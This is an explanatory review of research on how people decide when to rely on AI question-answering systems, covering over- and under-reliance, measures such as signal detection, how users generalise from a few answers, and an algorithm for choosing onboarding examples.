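# Helping users infer where an AI system is reliable from contrasting examples and highlighted evidence

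## The problem: knowing when to rely on an AI system's answer

In question answering, a computer system receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots all do this, and all of them make mistakes, so users have to decide whether to rely on each answer or look for one some other way. Researchers in human–computer interaction and natural language processing study how people make that decision. They have also tested ways to help people decide well, including practice examples that show where a system tends to fail, and highlighted words or quoted evidence beside an individual answer.

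### Forms of question answering

Experiments in this field use four forms of the task, which differ in where the answer comes from and therefore in how much a user can check.

In passage-based question answering, the system receives a question and a text and has to find the answer in the text. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses questions from HotpotQA, a collection built on Wikipedia paragraphs. Answering them requires combining facts from different places. The user also sees the passage and could answer alone, so the system mainly saves reading time. Mozannar et al. deleted one supporting sentence from each passage to make the task harder and give people a reason to want help.

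In open-domain question answering, the system receives a question without an accompanying passage. One component, the retriever, searches a large document collection for promising passages, and another, the reader, picks the answer out of them. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used real Google queries that a model answered from Wikipedia. Users often do not know the answer to questions such as "Who plays the Joker in the Lego Batman movie?", so a displayed passage gives them new information.

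A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers by generating text, can also answer from what it learned in training, without any documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs this way on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics and told them to abstain when unsure. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. When GPT-5 failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. By September 2026, the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had risen to 67%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That model still didn't answer a third of the questions correctly, and users have only the text of an answer to judge it by. *Measuring and Mitigating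 Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLMs state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

Multiple-choice questions let a user compare the system's answer with the alternatives. MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 12,000 graduate-level questions with ten options each, according to Artificial Analysis, so random guessing scores about 10%.

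### Mental models, trust and reliance

In psychology, a mental model is a simplified representation of the world that people use to take in new information and make predictions (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Here the term refers more narrowly to a user's beliefs about which questions the AI system will answer correctly. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents these beliefs as a function m: x → {T, F}, which assigns each input x either "trust the system here" or "do not".

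Mozannar and colleagues build the same idea into a model of the whole decision. The user sees some view Z of the question and a message A from the system, which may contain its answer, an explanation or nothing useful. A function r(Z, A), which they call the rejector, then determines whether the final answer is the system's (r = 1) or the user's own (r = 0). The rejector is the user's mental model of the system, so teaching someone about the system means changing r without changing their own skill at the task. The two-valued function can be used in calculations, although real beliefs come in degrees and people do not always act on them.

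Trust is an attitude, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as a willingness to grant the benefit of the doubt, while reliance is the act of following the system's answer. The two can differ because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Higher reported trust is therefore not evidence that users have become better at spotting errors.

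Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. Older research on automation called these misuse and disuse. Some researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, define over-reliance more broadly to include giving a machine a decision that it should not have been given, whether or not its output is correct. The experiments on question answering mostly use the narrower definition because they can score it against a known answer.

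Deferral means letting the system answer in one's place, sometimes before seeing its answer. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants read a question and its passage and could press a button labelled "Let AI answer for you". The screen did not show the system's answer, so participants had to decide whether to defer using only the question, the passage and their beliefs about the system's strengths.

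### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose users ask a system 200 questions, 100 on geography and 100 on tax law. The system is right on 95% of the geography questions and 45% of the tax law questions. A user working alone is right on 70% of each. The possible policies give the following results.

| Policy | Team accuracy | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
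| Always rely | 70% | 140 of 140 | 60 of 60 |
| Never rely | 70% | 0 of 140 | 0 of 60 |
| Rely on geography only | 82.5% | 95 of 140 (68%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Rely on tax law only | 57.5% | 45 of 140 (32%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Accept exactly the correct answers | 91% | 140 of 140 | 0 of 60 |

Telling this user that the system is 70% accurate would be truthful and useless. The user is 70% accurate too, so the figure gives no reason to prefer either source. All of the 12.5-point gain in the third row comes from knowing where the system is good. The fourth row is a warning that a mistaken mental model can do more damage than having none. (The 91% in the last row assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The user then answers the 60 questions that the system got wrong and gets 42 of them right.)

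Bansal and colleagues showed something similar with real people, in a game where players judged whether box-like objects were defective. A simulated assistant recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on all blue squares, which players had to discover from feedback. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. If they declined the advice, they got the right answer another way but earned nothing. Always accepting therefore earned zero on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as never accepting. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the experimenters replaced the assistant with one that was right 85% of the time. Teams did worse than those that kept the weaker assistant if the new version made errors where the old one had been reliable, because players had to learn a new rule. They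 did better if the new version only removed some of the old errors. The game is very different from question answering, and its error rule was more clear-cut than any real model's, but it shows that a team can perform worse after its assistant becomes more accurate.

Even recent AI systems are quite uneven in their reliability. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that scores models on both answering correctly and abstaining when they should, Qwen3.5 scored 0.72 on commonsense questions and 0.25 on medicine. Stronger models make fewer errors, though not necessarily where a person would expect them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest of November 2026, on simple tasks with and without images. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. Across 19 task categories, models tended to be more accurate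 where people were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.64. For example, people had the most trouble with logical deduction, which gave the models almost none, but they could easily count objects in a picture, which was hard for the models.

That correlation may not hold for everyday questions, because the benchmark was built from questions that at least one model got wrong. It is still a good reason not to assume that the questions a user finds hard are the ones a system is likely to get wrong. Users who haven't seen how the system performed in the past would naturally assume this.

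### Learning the limits in advance and checking the answer at hand

The user who relies on the system only for geography still accepts five wrong geography answers and leaves 45 correct tax law answers unused. Knowing more about the system's overall accuracy on each topic will not change that. Reducing those numbers requires either dividing the topics more finely or judging answers individually.

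Users can be taught about a system before they use it, or helped to check each answer as it arrives. In teaching, the user works through examples, sees which ones the system gets right and wrong, and forms a rule such as "good at geography, bad at tax law". Mozannar and colleagues call this an onboarding phase, and they hid the system's answers in the later test so that only the learned rule could guide people. To help with checking, the interface might highlight the words in the passage that support the answer, or quote the Wikipedia sentence it came from. González and colleagues showed participants the answer, in some conditions with such evidence, and asked them to accept or reject it.

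Teaching users in advance can only work if errors gather in regions, meaning groups of similar questions on which the same decision about relying on the system is usually best, and if people can recognise a region when they meet it. Kelly and colleagues' results are mixed on whether errors gather this way. Errors did gather by broad type of task, as the 18 models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83% on visual ones. Among close variants of one task, however, failure on one version only weakly predicted failure on another (the correlation was 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models). A user could learn from examples that counting objects is risky, but one miscounted picture would be weak evidence that the system will miscount a similar one.

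Checking has no such requirement, since an error can occur anywhere. It works only if the evidence looks different when the answer is wrong and the user notices the difference. A quoted sentence that contains the system's answer but does not answer the question can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Mozannar and colleagues argue that explanations of single answers are also incomplete, because an explanation may support the system's answer without showing the user how to weigh that answer against their own judgement. On this view, the two kinds of help complement each other, and a user can have both.

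### Acceptance rates and team accuracy

González and colleagues use the word error-detectability for a user's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their main measure of it was accuracy, the share of answers that users rightly accepted or rightly rejected, and they also recorded the bonus money earned and the time taken. Two further measures split accuracy into its parts:

- the rate of accepting correct answers, which is the share of the system's correct answers that users accept (higher is better);
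- the rate of accepting incorrect answers, which is the share of its wrong answers that users accept (lower is better).

The rate at which users accept the system's incorrect answers measures over-reliance, and the rate at which they reject its correct answers measures under-reliance. Team accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct when a person works with the system, depends on both rates and on how accurate the person and the system are alone.

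Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the case in which people answer first, then see the system's answer, and may switch. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and q the system's. Let H be the rate at which people switch to a correct answer that contradicts their own, and F the rate at which they switch to a wrong one. If people keep their answer whenever the system agrees, and the two make their mistakes independently, then

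team accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH.

The terms stand for the cases where both are right, where the person is right and resists bad advice, and where the person is wrong and takes good advice. Berger and colleagues estimated the switching rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the system's correct answer in only 34% of cases where their own was wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where the system's was wrong. Correct advice contradicted the person in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice did so in 13%. Rejecting good advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points (0.21 × 0.66), and accepting bad advice lowered it by under 3 (0.13 × 0.20). Under-reliance did more harm to accuracy than over-reliance in these datasets, although over-reliance gets most of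 the attention in this literature.

Team accuracy alone, or the overall share of right accept-or-reject decisions, doesn't show whether users have changed how often they accept correct answers, wrong answers, or both. Suppose users of a plain interface accept 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and adding highlights raises these rates to 90% and 69%. If the system is right 80% of the time, the share of right decisions rises from 68% to 78%, and the highlights look like a success. If the system is right half of the time, the share falls from 65% to about 60%. Users behave the same way in both cases, accepting more correct answers and more wrong ones when they see highlights.

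Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates how readily users accept answers from how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Here H is the rate at which users accept correct answers, F is the rate at which they accept wrong ones, and z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the leaning towards yes or no is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], with negative values favouring acceptance. In the invented example, d′ barely moves, from 0.78 to 0.79, while c drops from −0.14 to −0.89, so the highlights have made users more trusting but practically no better at detecting errors.

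An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from multimodal AI, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The study also found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right.

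A user who rejects every answer catches every error, so counting only caught errors can make indiscriminate distrust look like good judgment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends placing true but surprising statements among the false ones and counting wrongly changed true statements as mistakes.

When to rely on an answer also depends on the stakes. With the payoffs that Bansal and colleagues set, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds 80%. González and colleagues paid 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and deducted 15 for accepting a wrong one, so the break-even point is 50%. A pair of acceptance rates that is fine for trivia may be unacceptable for drug doses, and judging this requires knowing both rates.

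Even the two rates don't show whether a user who accepts a correct answer was persuaded by it or already agreed with it. That is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked people for their own answer first. Long LLM answers are harder to measure because they can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a user may keep part of the text, rewrite part and ask a follow-up question about the rest. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measures like how much of the system's text remains in the user's final version. Tasks with short answers and a known solution avoid this problem, but they are less and less like the way people use chatbots.

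## How people generalise from a few answers they have seen

A user who hasn't been taught a system's strengths still draws conclusions from each answer. Seeing it solve a physics problem may lead them to expect that it can do chemistry too, and a silly mistake may lower their expectations of it on every subject. Since 2023, several research groups have measured what people conclude from such experiences and compared it with what the systems could do.

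### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these conclusions the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′. To measure it, they ran an online survey. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely an LLM was to get it right. They then saw how an LLM had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the LLM. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in the benchmarks MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains puzzles meant to be difficult for LLMs.

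In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates because they saw no connection between the questions. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. On 492 test pairs, BERT's predictions of whether people would revise their estimates had an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, so the content of the questions mattered too. The 0.81 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers took the test pairs from the top and bottom of BERT's own ranking.

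People changed their minds more often after wrong answers than after right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The question's difficulty also seemed to matter. For example, people would gain little confidence in an LLM's chemistry if they saw it answer a basic question about colour correctly, but they would doubt its chemistry if they saw it get that question wrong.

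Vafa and colleagues also checked, on a small scale, whether such inferences are more accurate about people than about LLMs. They used 585 pairs of questions on high school chemistry and logical deduction, and told respondents that the answers came from humans or AI systems without saying which. Respondents' confident predictions about the next answer were correct more often when a human had given it. This held both when they predicted a right answer and when they predicted a wrong one, and a difference in overall accuracy between humans and LLMs could not explain both results. Respondents' sense of which questions go together fitted humans better, at least for these two subjects.

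### Why a more capable model can do worse

If people choose which questions to give a model, its results depend on their choices as well as its ability. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users of the first model realise that it can only do arithmetic, so they give it only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. Users of the second see it handle advanced calculus and assume it can do the easier kind too, so they give it all 300 questions and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

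The second model can answer every question that the first can, and the two are worth the same if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. But in the game by Bansal and colleagues, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, so the first model earns $4 and the second loses $8.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight LLMs on how well people's expectations matched their performance. For each question, the score is

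yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's estimate. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. A higher α gives more weight to the wrong answers, as a user would when mistakes are expensive. Such a user should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and α = 99 to one of 99%. The researchers rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. Five of the eight models scored as follows.

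| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. This reversal is the paper's best-known result, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, almost the whole score comes from doubt about wrong answers, so 0.379 means that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure is about 61%. The estimates also came from applying BERT's model of human beliefs to 500 sampled pairs of questions, not from people who had used these LLMs. The calculus example shows that a better model can be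 worse to work with, but the table is only weak evidence that this was true of GPT-4.

Individual failures are easier to interpret. Some respondents saw a correct answer to a puzzle about players who swap positions in a soccer match and, as most people would, became more confident that the LLM would solve an almost identical puzzle. Llama-2 (70B) solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

### Learning a system's separate strengths

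People who see many of a system's answers may notice that it is better at some subjects than at others. In a January 2023 experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a counterpart, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The AI answers came from versions of early LLM systems, UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, chosen to be about as accurate on each topic as the human counterparts.

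The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, the statistical approach behind many standardised exams. In its simplest form,

score = f(a − d),

where a is the test-taker's ability, d is the difficulty of the questions, and f turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some random variation. Exam boards use real scores to work out a and d. Here the researchers also used participants' guesses about their counterpart, so that a became the ability that a participant believed the counterpart to have. They could then compare a version with one general ability against a version with a separate ability for each topic.

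Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback corrected most of the error in these expectations within four to six sets, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

The version with four abilities predicted participants' estimates better for both AI and human counterparts, so people noticed differences between topics. But they expected an AI system's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. With the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though their first guesses for maths and video games had been too low. By the last round, their estimates still differed less between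 topics than the real scores did. Someone with these beliefs would use the system too much for topics where it is weak and too little for those where it is strong.

Beliefs about an assistant's reliability can carry over even between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they chose whether to let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Someone who had just seen the assistant do well on pictures would therefore start the grammar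 task expecting too much of it.

Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they would have by following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Ten rounds were often too few to correct inaccurate starting beliefs.

This is compatible with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which seeing one answer usually didn't change people's beliefs about an unrelated question. People form a general impression of how good an assistant is over ten rounds, but a single answer about a sitcom is weak evidence of that.

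### Questions that people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system by how hard its tasks are for humans. They call this human projection and describe it with a simple equation:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

At λ = 0, people correctly judge what is hard for the AI, while at λ = 1 they assume that the same things are hard for it as for humans.

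The second part of the theory concerns what a success or failure shows about ability. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20%. The weak student is six times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Failing an easy problem is therefore a clearer sign of weakness than failing a hard one. Likewise, solving a hard problem is a clearer sign of strength than solving an easy one. This is a sound way to judge students, but it is misleading when applied to a system whose errors have nothing to do with what students find hard.

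In August 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Dreyfuss and Raux gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people. Yet 911 participants who were paid to predict its performance accurately gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on problems people find easy and underestimated it on those people find hard.

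Participants also learned from examples as the theory predicts. In another part of the experiment, they saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem, then revised their prediction for a different, difficult one. When ChatGPT succeeded, each additional 50 points of human difficulty in the problem they saw raised the revised prediction by about 8 percentage points. When it failed, the same increase in difficulty made the drop in their prediction about 4 percentage points smaller.

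People did not always lose this habit with experience. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a random human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the grade school problems and 23% of the high school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to use humans for the grade school problems and the AI for the high school problems. When the AI was named Morgan and typed out its sample answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything, and 55% made the best choice. When the instructions presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything, and 73% made the best choice.

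Choosing the AI for everything would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 for the best choice and more than the 10.1 for using only humans. The improvement in choices also calls for some caution, because an earlier group of 309 participants chose the AI for everything less often under the black-box description too, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many of these participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard, and added the school levels for the second group.

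Strange errors can put users off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. Half saw answers that missed the point in an understandable way, as if a parent had asked which car seat to buy and been told where to install it. The other half saw answers that were equally useless but made less sense, as if the parent had been recommended baby food. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group than in the first. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the first. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of those who chose the articles were probably giving up a helpful tool.

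### When errors fall on easy tasks

If failure on an easy task is a worse sign than failure on a hard one, people should be less willing to pay for a tool that makes easy mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and preregistered hypotheses in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. The task was to produce diagrams from written instructions, which is less like question answering than trivia or maths but closer to how people use generative AI at work.

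Participants first watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each successful diagram. For each diagram, they bid the most they would pay to try. The computer then drew a random price, and they paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. Because the bid decides whether they buy but not what they pay, the best strategy is to bid what the attempt is worth to them. A bid of 25 cents suggests that someone sees about an even chance of success.

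The number of errors mattered. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. These differences are small, considering that the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill as well.)

The type of error made no clear difference. Participants bid 23 cents on average after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could well be chance. The researchers had predicted that the gap would grow with more errors, but it did not. Their last hypothesis was that a given number of errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as that number plus two on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. This held for three errors on easy diagrams against five on hard ones, and narrowly failed for one against three. But two additional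 errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the three-against-five comparison would probably have passed even if difficulty had made no difference.

The result does not disprove human projection. The data are still compatible with an effect as large as that of two additional errors. The main test also compared bids averaged over simple and complex diagrams. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Other results hinted at an effect. Easy errors lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI is more than hard errors did, and people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

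Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People accept that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, because they know what it can do. In the demonstration by Anthis and colleagues, the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the errors were all at one end, so the pattern was easy to spot. By contrast, participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief-updating experiment saw one success or failure and had to guess the rest of the pattern.

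### Do people judge machines as they judge each other?

Most of these results can be explained by people assuming that abilities go together in machines as they do in humans. Someone who can do calculus can almost always do arithmetic, so it's reasonable to infer one from the other in a person. The comparison by Vafa and colleagues supports this explanation, since the same kind of inference worked better for human answers than for LLM answers. The maths predictions also support it. How hard a question was for humans affected predictions about ChatGPT only half as strongly as predictions about people, but this was at least partly because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the effect on predictions about people was almost the same as for ChatGPT.

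In the trivia experiment, people expected an AI system's knowledge of art and video games to be more closely related than a person's. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people simply assume an AI's abilities are linked in the same way as a person's. They also relied less on their own abilities when judging an AI than when judging another person. People may borrow the human ranking of questions from easy to hard, but see a machine as having something closer to a single general ability. Both habits lead people to overestimate the system in some cases and underestimate it in others.

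| What the user sees | What the user expects | Likely mistake if the system's abilities are uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a question that people find hard | Success on easier ones | Over-reliance on the easier questions |
| Failure on a question that people find easy | Failure on harder ones | Under-reliance on the harder questions |
| Good answers on one topic | Good answers on other topics | Over-reliance on its weak topics |
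| Poor answers on one topic | Poor answers on other topics | Under-reliance on its strong topics |
| A bizarre misunderstanding | Poor answers in general | Under-reliance on the whole system |

Whether it is worse to trust an AI system too much or too little depends on the situation. In the mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers who overrate an AI system put too little of their own effort into each project, and over some range a more capable system then makes their total results worse. Workers who underrate it still benefit as the system improves, but more slowly. Qi and Wang assume that the misjudgement persists as the system improves, and they did not test the model on people. In Berger and colleagues' data, by contrast, ignoring good advice did more harm than following bad advice.

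What people find difficult can sometimes indicate where an AI system will fail. People can often predict which images a computer will misclassify, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), and image recognition systems have trouble with poor light, motion blur and partly hidden objects, much as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of LLMs to simulate people in research, notes that human-like responses can lead even researchers to expect LLMs to generalise from one task to another as humans do.

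The LLMs in the experiments on maths, trivia and general knowledge date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would solve most of those questions, but human difficulty is no better a guide to the errors that remain. The 18 models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* tended to do better on the kinds of task where people did worse. A user who saw one of them solve a difficult logic puzzle would have good reason to trust it with another puzzle, but not with counting the objects in a photograph.

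## Choosing which examples to show

Anyone teaching users about an AI system can show them only a few of the questions it has answered. People draw broad conclusions from single answers, so badly chosen examples could mislead them. Mozannar and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. They model mathematically how a user learns from examples, then look for the small set after which this modelled user and the AI would together give the fewest wrong answers.

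### A mathematical model of the learner

The deferral rule is the rejector r(Z, A), where Z is again the user's view of the question and A is the AI's message. The final answer, M(Z, A), is the AI's if r = 1 and the user's own, given by the human predictor h, if r = 0. Mozannar and colleagues assume that teaching does not change h, because they have in mind users who already know their field.

Before any teaching, the user follows a prior rule, g₀(Z, A), which also equals 1 or 0. Someone who has only heard about chatbots inventing facts might start with g₀ = 0 for everything, while an enthusiast might start with g₀ = 1.

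Each teaching example then adds a lesson, made up of the question zᵢ, the best decision for it, rᵢ, and a similarity threshold γᵢ. The lesson applies to a new question Z if K(Z, zᵢ) > γᵢ, where K is a function that measures how similar two questions are. The paper calls γᵢ a radius, but a higher γᵢ shrinks the region where the lesson applies, because fewer questions are similar enough.

Let B(Z) be the set of lessons that apply to a new question. The user's rule after teaching is

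r(Z, A) = vote(B(Z)) if at least one lesson applies, and g₀(Z, A) if none does.

In the vote, each lesson counts in proportion to its similarity to the new question:

vote(B(Z)) = the k in {0, 1} with the larger value of Σ 1[rᵢ = k] K(Z, zᵢ) / Σ K(Z, zᵢ),

where both sums run over the lessons in B(Z), and 1[rᵢ = k] is 1 if lesson i recommends decision k and 0 if it does not. Suppose a user has learned to rely on the AI for music but not for football, and meets a question about a song that football fans sing. If its similarity is 0.6 to the music example and 0.5 to the football one, and both lessons apply, music wins with 55% of the vote. A second football lesson with a similarity of 0.4 would reverse the decision.

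To choose examples for a particular user, the teacher needs estimates of h, g₀ and K. For h, the teacher only needs to know how likely the user is to get each question wrong, which past work might show. A short test could reveal g₀. Without one, Mozannar and colleagues suggest assuming that people defer when their own chance of error is high. For K, they propose either learning from people which questions seem alike or using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

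### The best decision and the team's loss

Let ℓ be the loss from an answer, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a question with the true answer yᵢ, the best decision is

rᵢ = 1 if E[ℓ(user's answer, yᵢ)] ≥ E[ℓ(AI's answer, yᵢ)], and 0 otherwise.

E means the expected value, since a user might answer the same question differently on another day. The AI gets the question if the two are equally good. For a teaching set D, the team's loss is the sum over all the available questions:

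L(D) = Σ ℓ(M(zᵢ, aᵢ; D), yᵢ).

This goal differs from teaching people to predict the AI's errors. Knowing that the AI will get a question wrong does not improve the team's answer if the user would get it wrong too. An AI that answers 60% of chemistry questions correctly is worth using for someone who answers 40% correctly, but is a bad choice for a chemist.

### Selecting examples one at a time

Mozannar and colleagues call their algorithm GREEDY-SELECT. It needs a set of questions with known answers that the AI did not see in training, and works as follows:

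1. Work out the best decision rᵢ for every question.
2. Start with an empty teaching set, so that the simulated user follows the prior rule everywhere.
3. Take each unused question as a possible example, and try as its γ each of its similarities to the other questions. Every such pair of question and γ defines a region.
4. Discard any region in which less than a share α of the questions have the same best decision as the example.
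5. For each remaining pair, calculate what the team's loss would be if the user learned that lesson too.
6. Add the pair that gives the lowest loss, and return to step 3 until the set has m examples.

The consistency constraint α controls how many exceptions a lesson may have. At α = 1, which the paper calls CONSISTENT-RADIUS, every question in the region must call for the same decision. At α = 0 (DOUBLE-GREEDY), there is no constraint, so a lesson that reduces the total loss may still give bad advice about some questions.

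Only the similarities between existing questions need to be tried, because the set of questions in this dataset that fall inside the region changes only at those values. Each region therefore also has a nearest question outside it and a farthest one inside it, which can serve as a contrasting pair when teaching people.

### An example with six questions

Suppose there are three questions about music and three about football. The AI gets all the music questions right and all the football questions wrong. The user gets two of the music questions wrong and everything else right. The similarities in the last column are invented.

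| Question | AI | User | Best decision | Similarity to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (music) | Right | Wrong | Rely on the AI | 1 |
| M2 (music) | Right | Right | Rely on the AI (tie) | 0.8 |
| M3 (music) | Right | Wrong | Rely on the AI | 0.7 |
| F1 (football) | Wrong | Right | Answer alone | 0.2 |
| F2 (football) | Wrong | Right | Answer alone | 0.15 |
| F3 (football) | Wrong | Right | Answer alone | 0.1 |

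A user who never defers starts with two errors, on M1 and M3. If the algorithm considers M1 as the first example, it compares these regions:

| γ | Questions in the region | Errors left | Share with the same best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | M1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | M1, M2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | M1, M2, M3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.15 | M1, M2, M3, F1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | M1, M2, M3, F1, F2 | 2 | 60% |

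The best choice is γ = 0.2, which covers all the music questions and no others. This one lesson removes both errors. A football lesson would not help this user, who already answers football questions without the AI.

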